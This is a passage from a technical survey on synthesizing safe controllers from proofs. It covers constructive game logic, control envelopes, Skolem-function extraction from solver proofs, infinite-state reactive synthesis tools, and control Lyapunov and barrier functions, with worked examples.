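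This is because every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, so its output cannot jump when the input changes slightly. A yes-or-no answer would have to jump at the boundary, but a minimum or maximum does not. In another example from *Constructive Game Logic*, one player cuts a cake into pieces of size x and 1 − x, and the other takes the larger piece. If x is a real number, a program can compute the size of the larger piece, max(x, 1 − x), but it cannot always determine which piece that is, since the two may be equal. Bohrer and Platzer proved that the division is fair when x is a fraction, since a program can compare fractions exactly.

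The printed rule for the car, however, is wrong when the car stops before the end of the interval T. The equation for a* describes the car at the end of the full interval, so it treats a car that stops early as rolling backwards for the rest of the time. With the same numbers as before, a car at position 7.9 with speed 0.3 gets a* = −0.41. It stops after 0.73 seconds, about 0.009 beyond the goal. The proof covers only the end of the interval and relies on the assumption that every earlier moment is then safe too. The rule can be corrected by braking at rate v²/(2(g − x)) whenever the car would stop within the interval. Here the rate is 0.45, and the car stops exactly at the goal.

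The theorem has a loophole that lets Angel win without moving the car. In the model, the car cannot move backwards, and Demon loses if the motion does not last longer than T/2. If Angel brakes while the car is standing at the start, the speed would immediately become negative, so the motion cannot run and Demon loses. Bohrer and Platzer had combined safety and arrival in one requirement to exclude trivial solutions. The loophole would close if a stopped car remained at rest until the end of the round.

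A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, would have rejected the mistaken step but would not have revealed the loophole, because the theorem is true as stated. No checker existed for this logic in 2020. Bohrer and Platzer wrote their proofs on paper and named a proof checker, an interpreter for games and a synthesis tool as the next step.

### Is the proof any easier than the controller?

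For the car, writing the proof is largely as hard as writing the controller, since people had to derive the formula for the acceleration before they could put it into the proof. But a person who writes only the controller still has to establish that it works. Bohrer and Platzer also argue that a proof changes what a machine has to do. Finding a winning strategy for a hybrid game is undecidable. Verifying a proof attempt is undecidable too if the machine has to fill every gap by itself, but people routinely complete such verifications with interactive tools by supplying the steps that the machine cannot find.

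In *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, Bohrer and Platzer (2020) acknowledged that software for games was far behind software for hybrid systems, which are games with only one player. They proved that inserting Angel's strategy into a game produces a hybrid system with the same guarantee. For example, suppose Demon pushes or pulls a cart from the left with force L = 1 or L = −1, Angel acts from the right with force R, and the cart's velocity is L + R. To keep the cart in place, Angel plays R = −L. With this rule written into the model, only Demon's choices are left. Existing tools such as ModelPlex and VeriPhy, which generate monitoring code from proofs about hybrid systems, could in principle handle the resulting system. According to the project's web page, *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, later work extended end-to-end verification tools to constructive hybrid games.

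### From one policy to all the safe ones

A constructive proof gives a single policy, but an engineer may want a list of all the safe actions, called a control envelope, so that another program can choose among them to save fuel or time. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such an envelope. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the possible actions and the safety property, and the algorithm fills in the conditions under which each action is safe.

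Game logic can express exactly which actions are safe, namely those that keep the system in the winning region. The resulting formula is of little use to a running controller, however, because it "cannot be executed without solving a game at runtime", as Kabra and colleagues put it. CESAR therefore searches for an explicit formula in ordinary arithmetic that implies the original.

It gets there by making the game harder for the controller. Suppose that a train at position p with speed v must stay short of point e, and can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. The controller decides at least once every T seconds. CESAR first allows only one action, repeated forever. The repeated rounds of braking then amount to a single continuous motion, which the algorithm can solve. The train is safe if

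e − p > v²/2B.

Accelerating is permissible if the train still satisfies this condition after the longest possible interval:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

For a train at 10 metres per second with A = B = 1 and T = 1, braking is safe if more than 50 metres remain, and accelerating is safe if more than 71 remain. Both actions are therefore permissible above 71 metres, and this overlap also avoids the need to compare real numbers exactly. A controller can be designed to accelerate only when a finite number of digits proves that the distance is above 71 metres, and to brake otherwise. At exactly 71 metres it brakes, which is safe.

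Repeating one action forever is not always enough. In another example, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down. From the horizontal part it has to go left and then turn down, so CESAR also considers plans with one switch between actions. This adds most of the horizontal part to the safe region, provided that the robot covers less than the corridor's width between two decisions. Allowing a second switch adds nothing. CESAR also computes states from which the environment can force a crash. If every state is either in this set or in the safe region, the safe region is the largest possible.

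The method has two limits. Its plans allow only finitely many switches, so they cannot cover a car that has to keep turning on a circular track, which needs infinitely many. The algorithm also relies on quantifier elimination, a procedure that removes "for every" and "there is" from statements about real numbers. The computation it needs grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Simplifying the formulas at intermediate stages helps considerably. With simplification, CESAR solved in 26 seconds a problem that it otherwise failed to finish in 20 minutes.

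*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removed the restriction to finitely many switches and extended the approach to general hybrid games, including games with an active opponent or a goal to reach. The method attaches to each point of the game program a formula that describes states from which the controller can still win. At each choice, the policy permits the actions that lead to a state satisfying the next formula. For a loop, the algorithm guesses an invariant and checks it, so a bad guess may waste time but does not make the policy unsafe.

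Their tool solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds each, including one that requires a vehicle to switch direction infinitely often. Neither CESAR nor NYCS, a tool for games that the user describes as automata, could solve any of the five. On CESAR's eight benchmark problems, the new tool took about as long as CESAR. On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter must avoid obstacles and reach a safe area, it solved 17 and ran out of time on the other 8, while NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS requires a specific number for every quantity in the model, whereas a formula from the new tool can cover every value of a quantity such as braking power, which may be unknown until the system runs.

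### What a classical proof still yields

Many existing proofs are classical, and some of them contain a program that their authors never intended. Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1933 how to turn every classical proof in arithmetic into a constructive proof of a weaker statement. Their double-negation translation replaces "there is a y with P(y)" by "it is impossible that every y fails P", and "A or B" by "A and B are not both false". Excluded middle then becomes "A and not-A are not both false", which has a constructive proof. For a theorem of the form "for every x there is a y with P(x, y)", the translation proves that, for every x, it is impossible that every y fails P(x, y), but this does not yet supply a y.

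In 1978, Harvey Friedman found a way to obtain it when a program can check P(x, y) for any given x and y. In constructive logic, "not B" means "B implies a contradiction", and the only special thing about a contradiction is that everything follows from it. The proof therefore remains valid under the A-translation, which replaces "a contradiction" throughout with some other statement A, and each basic statement Q with "Q or A", which A implies.

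Now fix x, and let A be the claim that some y satisfies P(x, y). Before the replacement, the proof established

if "some y satisfies P(x, y)" implies a contradiction, then there is a contradiction.

After it, the proof establishes

if "some y satisfies P(x, y) or A" implies A, then A.

The condition in the second statement is true. If P(x, y) holds, then y is an example that proves A, and otherwise A is already given. So the proof of A is constructive, and the Curry-Howard correspondence turns it into a program that finds y.

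For example, every infinite sequence of non-negative whole numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), ... has an n with f(n + 1) ≥ f(n). The classical proof takes n to be a position where the sequence has its smallest value, so the next value cannot be smaller. No program can find the smallest value of an arbitrary infinite sequence. But the proof uses the minimum for only one comparison, so a program can assume that f(0) is the smallest value and check f(1). If f(1) is at least as large, the program returns 0. Otherwise it assumes that f(1) is the smallest and checks f(2), continuing in this way until the next value is at least as large. For a sequence that begins 5, 3, 4, it revises its assumption once and returns 1. Each revision lowers the value, so the program makes at most f(0) revisions. This kind of program, which revises an assumption when it fails, underlies the continuation-passing interpretation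 of classical logic that Bohrer and Platzer mention.

Plain search through y = 0, 1, 2 and so on would also find a suitable y, as in the search lemma. The translation adds a constructive proof that the search ends. It often gives a better search too, because the program follows the reasoning of the original proof.

The guarantee does not extend to statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, P(x, y, z)". The claim about halting has this form: for every program p there is a y such that for every n, if p halts at step n, then n ≤ y. It has a classical proof, but no program computes y from p, so no translation can extract one. Friedman's argument fails at the proof of the condition, which would require going from "for every z, P(x, y, z) or A" to "either P(x, y, z) for every z, or A", and so knowing the results of infinitely many checks. A program can still guess y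 = 0, run p, and correct the guess if p halts. The guess is eventually right, but in general no program can determine when it is final.

Claims about safe control often have this form too: for every state there is an action such that, for every future course of the disturbance, some continuation keeps the system safe. Such a claim can be true even if no program computes the action, as in Rabin's game. With a controlled invariant set that meets the conditions of the search lemma, the claim reduces to "every state in the set has an action that passes the check". If states and actions are whole numbers or fractions, Friedman's method applies to this simpler claim, so a classical proof of it in arithmetic gives a constructive proof that the search for an action ends.

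## Extracting witnesses from the proofs of automated solvers

People wrote the constructive proofs described so far. An SMT solver can often find a proof without help, but its answer may be the single word "valid". Suppose the solver has proved the following claim:

for every safe state and every input, there is a safe next state that the controller can bring about.

The missing witness is a Skolem function. For a true claim of the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", this is a function h such that R(x, h(x)) holds for every x. If R means "y is greater than x", for example, h(x) = x + 1 is a Skolem function. In the claim about control, x is the current state and input, and y is the next state, so h is a policy for one step. Since h always leads to another safe state, a program that applies it in a loop keeps the system safe forever. The search lemma achieves the same by trying out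 actions while the system runs, whereas a Skolem function moves that search to the design stage, so the running system only has to evaluate a formula.

### From a contract to a C program

Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability*, describe JSyn, a tool that generates C code in this way. Its input is a contract, which consists of assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. In a small example, a component reads two numbers x and y and outputs a truth value z, with two guarantees:

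- If x ≤ y, then z is true.
- If x ≥ y, then z is false.

When x = y, both guarantees apply and no value of z satisfies them, so the contract is unrealizable. Assuming x ≠ y makes it realizable. The claim to prove is then that for all x and y with x ≠ y, some z satisfies both guarantees.

JSyn passes such claims to AE-VAL, a program that decides whether they are valid and extracts a Skolem function in the process. AE-VAL repeatedly uses an SMT solver to find an example, then generalizes it. For the small contract, the solver might first find x = 1, y = 2 with z true, which AE-VAL generalizes to "if x < y, z is true". The solver then looks for an allowed input outside this case and might find x = 2, y = 1, where z has to be false, which gives the second rule, "if x > y, z is false". No allowed input remains, so the claim is valid, and the two rules form the Skolem function. Without the assumption,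 the inputs with x = y would remain, the solver would find no z for them, and AE-VAL would report that the claim is invalid.

This contract concerns one step at a time, but others also depend on what happened before. JSyn handles them by k-induction, a form of induction that looks back over k steps. Call a path compliant if every step on it satisfies the guarantees and every input satisfies the assumptions. Call it extendable if, for every allowed next input, some next state satisfies the guarantees. After confirming that an initial state exists, JSyn looks for a depth k at which two checks succeed:

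- Base check: every compliant path of fewer than k steps from an initial state is extendable.
- Extension check: every compliant path of k steps, starting from any state at all, is extendable.

If the base check succeeds, a program can take its first k steps. If the extension check also succeeds, the program can continue forever, because its last k steps always form a compliant path. JSyn starts at k = 0 and increases k until the extension check succeeds or the base check fails. Both checks have the form "for every ... there is", so AE-VAL can supply a Skolem function for each of the first k steps and one more for all later steps.

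JSyn inserts these functions into a fixed C template. The resulting program stores the recent values of every variable in arrays. It calls each of the first k functions once, reading new inputs before each call, and then enters an endless loop. Each round, it reads the inputs, calls the last function and shifts the stored values by one place. For the small contract, k is 0, and the loop in effect reads x and y and sets z to the truth value of x < y.

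Katis and colleagues had proposed the idea earlier in a workshop paper, but that version could not produce a program because AE-VAL returned a Skolem relation. A relation describes which outputs are acceptable, such as "z > x", whereas a C program has to assign one particular value. The relation could also describe several outputs in terms of each other. JSyn therefore adds a step that fixes the outputs one at a time, so that each depends only on the inputs and on outputs already fixed. If there are several lower or upper bounds, it first keeps only the tightest. For real numbers, it then chooses values as follows:

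| What the relation requires of z | Value assigned to z |
|---|---|
| z = e | e |
| l < z < u | the midpoint of l and u |
| z > l | l + 1 |
| z < u | u − 1 |
| l < z < u and z ≠ h | the midpoint of l and u, or, if that equals h, the midpoint of l and h |

The paper prints u + 1 in the fourth case, which must be a mistake, since that value violates the bound. Rounding can also break a correct rule, because the C programs use floating-point numbers instead of reals. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the third rule would return l itself. Katis and colleagues left rounding errors to future work.

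### What a shallow proof establishes

Katis and colleagues generated programs for 58 contracts, 55 of which needed only depth 0 and three of which needed depth 1. At depth 0, the extension check establishes that every state, even one that already violates the contract, has an acceptable successor. At depth 1, the check has to cover only states that a compliant step can reach.

One of the three depth-1 contracts describes a detector with states 0 to 3. If the detector reads a 1 in state 0, it must move to state 2, but once an alarm condition holds, it must be in state 3. The proof fails at depth 0 because it has to cover a detector in state 0 with the alarm condition already true, which would have to move to both states on reading a 1. No step that satisfies the contract leads to that combination, so depth 1 is enough. JSyn's program for this contract is 144 lines long and fills in moves that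 the contract leaves open, such as the return from state 1 to state 0. The detector was meant to detect two equal inputs in a row, but the contract compares the total numbers of ones and zeros after the first input, so a program can satisfy it and still miss the two zeros in 0, 1, 0, 0.

The method can also reject a realizable contract, because its checks cover every compliant path, including those a good controller would avoid. Suppose the contract for the vehicle in front of the wall requires only that the distance never fall below zero, and each slip reaches the program as the next input. The vehicle can accelerate and comply at every step until it is too close to stop. That path has no compliant continuation, so the base check fails at some depth and JSyn reports "unrealizable", even though a vehicle that never moves satisfies the contract.

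Depth 1 is enough if the contract instead requires at least 2, 5 and 9 metres left for speeds 1, 2 and 3 respectively, because every compliant state then has a compliant successor. But these thresholds come from the winning region, which JSyn does not compute. Katis and colleagues cite a machine-checked proof for the realizability algorithm, but it covers only "realizable" verdicts. Their own machine-checked proofs about the Skolem functions cover depths 0 and 1.

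Each of the 58 contracts came with a hand-written implementation in Lustre, a language for control software. Katis and colleagues compiled these to C with full optimization and compared them with JSyn's programs. JSyn's code was larger in only five cases. It was slower for the two most complex contracts, about as fast for those of medium complexity, and faster for the simplest. However, the comparison favors JSyn because its programs do only what the contracts require, and the hand-written ones may do more. Katis and colleagues suggest using the generated programs as placeholders, so that engineers can verify a whole system before they have written all its components.

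### Skolem functions for Boolean formulas

If every variable is either true or false, the claims become quantified Boolean formulas, which add "for every" and "there is" to ordinary Boolean logic. Skolem functions serve as a certificate that such a formula is true. The solver that produces them need not be trusted, because anyone can check the certificate by substituting the functions into the formula and using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be true, to determine whether any input makes the result false.

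A Skolem function can also come directly from a proof. Suppose that for every input, at least one value of an output z satisfies the formula. Then no input makes both of the following statements true:

- z = false does not work.
- z = true does not work.

A SAT solver can prove this contradiction by resolution, a method that combines clauses until they conflict. From the proof, a program can extract a Craig interpolant, a formula I that contains only the variables shared by the two statements, which are the inputs. The first statement implies I, and the second contradicts it. Setting z to the value of I is always correct. If I is true, the second statement is false, so z = true works. If I is false, the first statement is false, so z = false works.

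In the small contract, z = false fails when x ≤ y, and z = true fails when x ≥ y. Both "x ≤ y" and "x < y" are interpolants under the assumption, and each implements the contract. They differ only when x = y, which the assumption excludes. Ye and Ruess describe the same technique for variables that have only one possible value, and they also use interpolants to derive missing assumptions.

*Dynamic Programming for Symbolic Boolean Realizability and Synthesis* (Lin, Tabajara and Vardi, 2024) constructs the functions from binary decision diagrams instead. A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and shares identical parts. Eliminating an output from the diagram leaves a condition on the inputs under which some value of that output works. For the small contract without its assumption, eliminating z leaves x ≠ y, which is exactly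 the assumption the contract needs. The paper's tool, DPSynth, eliminates the outputs step by step, combining only the clauses that contain the outputs it is about to eliminate. It then works backwards through the intermediate diagrams to build a function for each output.

DPSynth also handles formulas that only some inputs can satisfy, which make up about 30% of its benchmarks. For example, a function that splits numbers into two smaller factors is still useful even though it cannot split primes. Lin and colleagues report that DPSynth generally scales better than an earlier tool based on decision diagrams, although planning the order of elimination takes time.

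### Solving in advance or at every step

A controller could also contain the solver and call it at every step to compute a suitable output. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) gives three reasons against this. The solver may not finish, especially on a small embedded computer. It may return different outputs for the same problem. Calling it also slows the controller's reactions.

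Their alternative combines Skolem functions with finite-state synthesis to handle temporal logic specifications that compare numbers. In one example, the next output y must be above 1 whenever the input x is below 2, and the current y must be at most x whenever x is at least 2. The method replaces each comparison with a Boolean variable and adds constraints for the combinations that can occur. A standard synthesis tool then builds a Boolean controller, which determines at each step which comparisons should be true. When x is at least 2, the controller may require y > 1 and y ≤ x, and a Skolem function from AE-VAL supplies 2. An engineer who prefers the largest suitable number can add that condition without changing the Boolean controller, and AE-VAL then returns x instead.

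The comparisons involve only numbers from the same step, so the Boolean controller contains all the memory and has finitely many states. Controllers that must store numbers of unlimited size, such as a count of waiting jobs, are much harder to synthesize.

### Infinite-state synthesis in 2025 and 2026

Synthesis of such controllers is undecidable. The abstract of *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* identifies a central difficulty in establishing when repeated behaviour ends in a desired state. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) divides the methods into two groups. One uses finite approximations that replace the numbers with Boolean variables. The other, which includes GenSys, computes sets of winning states directly.

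The direct computation may never stop. Suppose the controller has to bring a whole number n down to 0 and can subtract 1 at each step. The computation works backwards from the goal. After the first round, it has established that the controller can win if n ≤ 1, after the second if n ≤ 2, and so on. The controller can win from every n, but each round adds only one more value, so the computation never covers them all.

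The tool Issy (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) avoids this by acceleration. It looks for a quantity that the controller can always reduce by at least a fixed amount until it reaches the goal. For the counter, that quantity is n. Since n cannot fall forever without reaching 0, one step of the computation can add every value of n to the winning set. The argument also contains the policy, which is to keep subtracting.

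*Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives a game in which one such quantity is not enough. The controller can reduce n only when a second number, m, is at most 0 or the environment permits it, and each time n falls, the environment resets m to any value. Otherwise, the controller can reduce m. Nobody can say in advance how many steps the game will take, but the controller wins because each step either reduces n or leaves n unchanged and reduces m. Existing tools failed on this game, and the paper's new method solves it by combining simple arguments into more complex ones.

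They compared the tools on 239 problems from the literature, giving each run 20 minutes, one processor core and 6 GB of memory. Not every tool could accept every problem.

| Tool | Problems it could accept | Solved | Timed out | Error or out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issy with the new method | 239 | 195 | 40 | 4 |
| Issy | 239 | 191 | 32 | 16 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 71 | 55 |
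| MuVal | 239 | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 37 | 96 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 59 | 127 |

The clearest result is that acceleration raises Issy's total from 113 to 191. The new method adds only four to that total, but it solves many of the harder problems that Heim and Dimitrova designed to need complex arguments. There are several of those problems that no tool has yet solved.

The low score for sweap is less reliable. Its developers had claimed in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* that it solved slightly more problems than the second-best tool for checking realizability, in a third of the time. Heim and Dimitrova translated the problems automatically. Sweap does not support inputs or outputs of unlimited size, so the translation spreads each such number over several steps. They acknowledge that this can slow sweap down, but rejected existing manual translations because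 some contained serious mistakes, such as contradictory assumptions. Both comparisons come from developers of competing tools. A separate paper on the tool, *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026), appeared in July 2026, so the January figures may not describe the current version.

Most of these figures concern only whether a controller exists. In the 2025 evaluation, Issy's main acceleration method found 130 specifications realizable, but Heim and Dimitrova obtained C programs for only 106 of them within the time and memory limits. This is a loss of 18%, compared with less than 3% for SemML 2.0 on finite-state specifications. Heim and Dimitrova attribute the gap to the heavy simplification of formulas and the possible need to synthesize Skolem functions. They report the same difficulty with the newer method, which decided one problem in 1 second but took 353 seconds to turn it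 into a program, and decided another in 39 seconds but produced no program within 20 minutes.

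## From Lyapunov and barrier functions to control formulas

To prove that a controller can reach its goal, Issy finds a quantity that the controller can always reduce. Control theorists use the same idea for plants that move continuously. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system settles at a resting point if some energy-like function of its state keeps falling until the system gets there. Such a Lyapunov function certifies that a system with a fixed policy is stable, while a control Lyapunov function certifies that a stabilizing policy exists.

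Suppose that a plant with state x and input u obeys

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x′ now means the rate of change of x, and that it should settle at x = 0. Let V be a smooth function that is zero at 0, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit far away. As the plant moves, V changes at the rate a + bu. Here a = ∇V·f is the rate without any input, and b = ∇V·g is what each unit of input adds. V is a control Lyapunov function if, at every state except 0, some input makes this rate negative. Where b is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign always does, so an engineer only has to check that a is negative wherever b is zero.

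### Two proofs that a policy exists

Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, proved that a plant of this form has a stabilizing policy if it has a control Lyapunov function. At each state, some input lowers V, and by continuity the same input lowers V throughout a small patch around that state. The policy uses that input within the patch. Where patches overlap, it applies a weighted average of their inputs, with weights that fade smoothly to zero at the edge of each patch. The average also lowers V, because V's rate of change, a + bu, is linear in u.

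When a plant is linear in the input, the average of two inputs that lower V also lowers V. This can fail for other plants. If V changed at the rate 1 − u², for example, the inputs 2 and −2 would both lower it at rate 3, but their average, 0, would raise it. For such plants, Artstein therefore needed relaxed controls, which in effect mix several inputs by switching between them very quickly.

The proof gives no rule for choosing the patches or their inputs. On a bounded region that excludes the resting point, finitely many patches are enough, and a program given bounds on how fast f, g and V can vary could find them by trial. But the policy would be a large table, and it would need ever smaller patches close to the resting point.

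Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, replaced the patches with a formula:

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b if b ≠ 0, and u = 0 if b = 0.

With this input, V changes at the rate −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative at every state except 0. Although the formula divides by b, u approaches zero near any nonzero state where b = 0, because a is negative there and the numerator shrinks like b⁴/(2|a|).

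Sontag derived the formula from a simple optimal control problem. At each state, he treated a and b as constants in a separate plant, z′ = az + bu, whose state z is a single number. The formula gives the input at z = 1 that minimizes the total of u² + b²z² over time. Where b is small, this total weights u² more heavily relative to z², which keeps the input small.

For example, let x′ = x + u, so that x runs away from 0 without control, and let V = x²/2. Then a = x² and b = x, and the formula gives

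u = −(x² + √(2x⁴)) / x = −(1 + √2)x.

The closed loop is x′ = −√2 x, so x converges to 0. If the formula had b² under the square root instead of b⁴, V would still fall, but the input would jump from about −1 to about 1 as x passed from positive to negative. With b⁴, the policy is continuous at 0 if small inputs are enough to lower V near 0, a condition called the small control property.

If some policy that is continuous at 0 and smooth elsewhere stabilizes the plant, then a control Lyapunov function V with the small control property exists, and the formula turns V into such a policy. The designer still has to find V. Sontag considered this usually easier than finding a policy directly, since proving that a policy works often requires a Lyapunov function anyway.

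### When the input is limited

Real motors have limited force, so suppose that |u| can be at most 1 in the example. A stabilizing policy still exists for every |x| below 1, because the maximum input against x is stronger than the drift. But the formula gives inputs within the limit only up to |x| = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414. Clipping its output to the range from −1 to 1 fixes this. Between 0.414 and 1, the clipped policy applies the maximum input against x, and x still moves towards 0.

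With a single input, clipping the formula's value to the permitted range gives an input that lowers V whenever some permitted input does. The inputs that lower V form a half-line that contains the formula's value. If the half-line also contains a permitted input, the clipped value lies between that input and the formula's value, so it also lowers V.

This reasoning fails with several inputs. Suppose that at some state V changes at the rate 1 + 0.9u₁ + 0.15u₂, and that each input must stay between −1 and 1. Setting both inputs to −1 lowers V at a rate of 0.05. Sontag's formula for several inputs gives about −2.49 and −0.41. Clipping changes only the first input, to −1, and V then rises at a rate of about 0.04.

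Even with one input, V can fall while the plant moves somewhere it can no longer be controlled. Consider a plant with z′ = z + u and y′ = u. As before, no permitted input can bring z back once |z| reaches 1. The function

V = (5z² − 6zy + 2y²)/2

is a control Lyapunov function when the input has no limit. At z = −0.9 and y = −5, the formula gives −1.40, which clipping turns into −1. This lowers V, but z passes −1 after about 0.05 seconds and the plant is lost. The input 1 would have kept the plant recoverable, and it would have lowered V too, only more slowly.

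The guarantee therefore needs a region V ≤ c where every state except the resting point has a permitted input that lowers V. *On unifying control barrier and Lyapunov functions using QP and Sontag's formula*, a 2024 paper with an application to tumour dynamics, uses such regions because the state cannot leave them under a policy that lowers V.

For such regions, Lin and Sontag (1991), in *A Universal Formula for Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, gave a formula that respects the limit without clipping. It divides Sontag's input by 1 + √(1 + b²). In the first example, this gives

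u = −(1 + √2)x / (1 + √(1 + x²)),

which reaches −1 exactly when x reaches 1. For several inputs, the formula limits their combined size. Other limits need other formulas. *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) provides one for inputs that must be positive, and applies it to a predator-prey model that Lin and Sontag's formula cannot handle.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

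A control barrier function does for safety what a control Lyapunov function does for stability. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it as a function B with two properties. Every state with B ≥ 0 is safe, and at each of these states some permitted input satisfies

a + bu + α(B) ≥ 0,

where a and b are now computed from B instead of V. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = cB, for example, the condition lets B fall at a rate of at most cB. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. The states with B ≥ 0 therefore form a controlled invariant set. Vertovec and colleagues use neural networks for B, which then need verification.

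The definition promises a suitable input at each state but does not choose one. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, contrast this with their own method, which verifies a certificate against one specific policy. Designers usually make the choice by starting from the input u₀ that a driver or another controller wants, and changing it as little as possible:

minimize |u − u₀|² subject to a + bu + α(B) ≥ 0.

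This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint, it has an explicit solution. Let s = a + bu₀ + α(B), which is negative when u₀ violates the constraint. Then

u = u₀ if s ≥ 0, and u = u₀ − sb/|b|² if s < 0.

Geometrically, the permitted inputs fill one side of a plane, and the formula moves u₀ straight to the nearest point on that side.

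Take the vehicle in front of the wall again, now in continuous time and without slipping. Its distance d and speed v obey d′ = −v and v′ = u, and it can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. Let B = d − v²/2, the distance that would be left after braking to a stop, and let α(B) = B. The constraint is then −v − vu + B ≥ 0, which for positive v means

u ≤ B/v − 1.

At d = 5 and v = 2, B is 3, so the vehicle may accelerate at 0.5 at most. If the driver asks for 1, then s = −1 and b = −2, and the formula returns 0.5. At d = 2 and v = 2, B is 0 and the vehicle has to brake at the full rate of 1. It never has to brake harder than that, because B/v − 1 is at least −1 whenever B ≥ 0.

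The formula can fail if B is poorly chosen. For example, if an engineer uses B = d − v²/4, which assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones, the constraint becomes u ≤ −2 when B reaches zero, and no permitted input satisfies it. Vertovec and colleagues' definition excludes this B because it requires a permitted input that satisfies the constraint.

With more constraints, the controller usually has to run a solver at every step, and the constraints can conflict. If the goal lies behind the wall, lowering V requires driving forward, but keeping B ≥ 0 requires stopping. A common remedy is to enforce the safety constraint strictly and allow violations of the stability constraint but penalize them.

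### Reading a policy from a value function

A Hamilton-Jacobi computation finds the largest safe region and a barrier function that covers all of it. It starts with a margin l(x), such as the signed distance to a wall, which is negative at unsafe states. The value function W(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur starting from x, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The largest safe region, also called the winning region, is the set of states with W ≥ 0.

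Let f(x, u, w) now denote the plant's rate of change under input u and disturbance w. Then W satisfies the equation

min{ l(x) − W(x), max over u of min over w of ∇W·f(x, u, w) } = 0.

Either the margin is already at its smallest, or W stays constant under the best play. The policy applies an input that attains the maximum, but it needs to do so only at the edge of the winning region, since some margin remains inside the region.

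For the vehicle, W equals the barrier function, d − v²/2, when v is positive, and d otherwise. When v is positive, ∇W·f = −v − vu, which is largest at u = −1, so the policy is to brake as hard as possible.

Often W is not differentiable everywhere. Suppose that a vehicle moves forward at speed 1 towards a block that extends from y = −1 to y = 1, and can move sideways at a speed u between −1 and 1. If the block is s metres ahead, the greatest clearance the vehicle can achieve is

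W = |y| + s − 1.

To the right of the centre line, where y is positive, W increases to the right, so the policy steers right. On the other side it steers left. On the centre line, W has a kink and no derivative. Steering left and steering right are equally good there, but their average is driving straight ahead. If s = 1, steering at full speed to either side just clears the block, whereas going straight for even a moment makes a collision unavoidable. A program that estimates the slope by comparing W at equal distances to the left and right gets zero, which provides no basis for steering.

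The program can avoid derivatives by computing W at the state each available action leads to and choosing an action with the highest value. This is the search lemma again, with W ≥ 0 as the membership test. At a kink, the program picks either side. *Feedback Stabilization and Lyapunov Functions* (Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues, 1998) gives a similar result for stability by constructing a discontinuous policy from a Lyapunov function with kinks. The policy brings the plant as close to the resting point as the designer likes.

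Near a kink, however, small measurement errors can make the program switch sides repeatedly and drive the vehicle straight at the block. One remedy is for the program to remember the side it chose and switch only for a clear reason. *Smooth patchy control Lyapunov functions* builds a stabilizing policy with memory from an ordered family of smooth local functions and proves that the policy tolerates measurement noise.

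### Plants that no continuous policy can stabilize

For some plants, jumps in the policy are unavoidable. On a circle, for example, a policy that brings a point back to a chosen position must push clockwise on one side of it and anticlockwise on the other. A continuous policy must therefore also be zero somewhere else on the circle, and a point that starts there stays there. *The Stabilization Problem* uses this argument to show that a continuous policy can fail globally even if the plant is easy to steer.

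Roger Brockett found in 1983 that the failure can also be local. He proved that if a smooth policy stabilizes a plant at 0, the plant must be able to move in every direction at every sufficiently small speed, using states and inputs close to 0. This follows from a topological argument. Around a stable resting point, one can continuously deform the field of velocities into one that points straight inwards, without any velocity becoming zero on the way. Any field that can be deformed this way takes every small value somewhere near the resting point. Orsi, Praly and Mareels showed in *Necessary conditions for stability and attractivity of continuous systems* that the condition still holds if the policy is only continuous.

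The standard counterexample is a plant that, like a car, cannot move directly sideways:

x₁′ = u₁, x₂′ = u₂, x₃′ = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂.

The inputs cannot change x₃ while x₁ and x₂ stay fixed, because both inputs would have to be zero, and then x₃ stays fixed too. The plant therefore fails Brockett's test, so no continuous policy stabilizes it. It can still reach every state. Driving x₁ and x₂ once anticlockwise around a closed loop lowers x₃ by twice the area of the loop. For example, a loop of area 1 takes the plant from (0, 0, 2) to the resting point.

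Sontag's formula shows that this plant has no smooth control Lyapunov function either. The plant does not move without input, so a is zero everywhere, and the formula for several inputs reduces to u₁ = −b₁ and u₂ = −b₂. If V were smooth, this policy would be continuous and stabilizing, which Brockett's theorem rules out.

In *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) generalized Brockett's test from single points to a wide class of sets and derived a related condition for policies that must keep the plant away from dangerous regions.

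Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, proved that if suitable inputs can steer a plant to the resting point from every state, then some policy, possibly discontinuous, stabilizes it. Their policy smooths a control Lyapunov function that may have kinks, then chooses the input that lowers the smoothed function fastest. It reduces the smoothing as the plant gets closer to the resting point.

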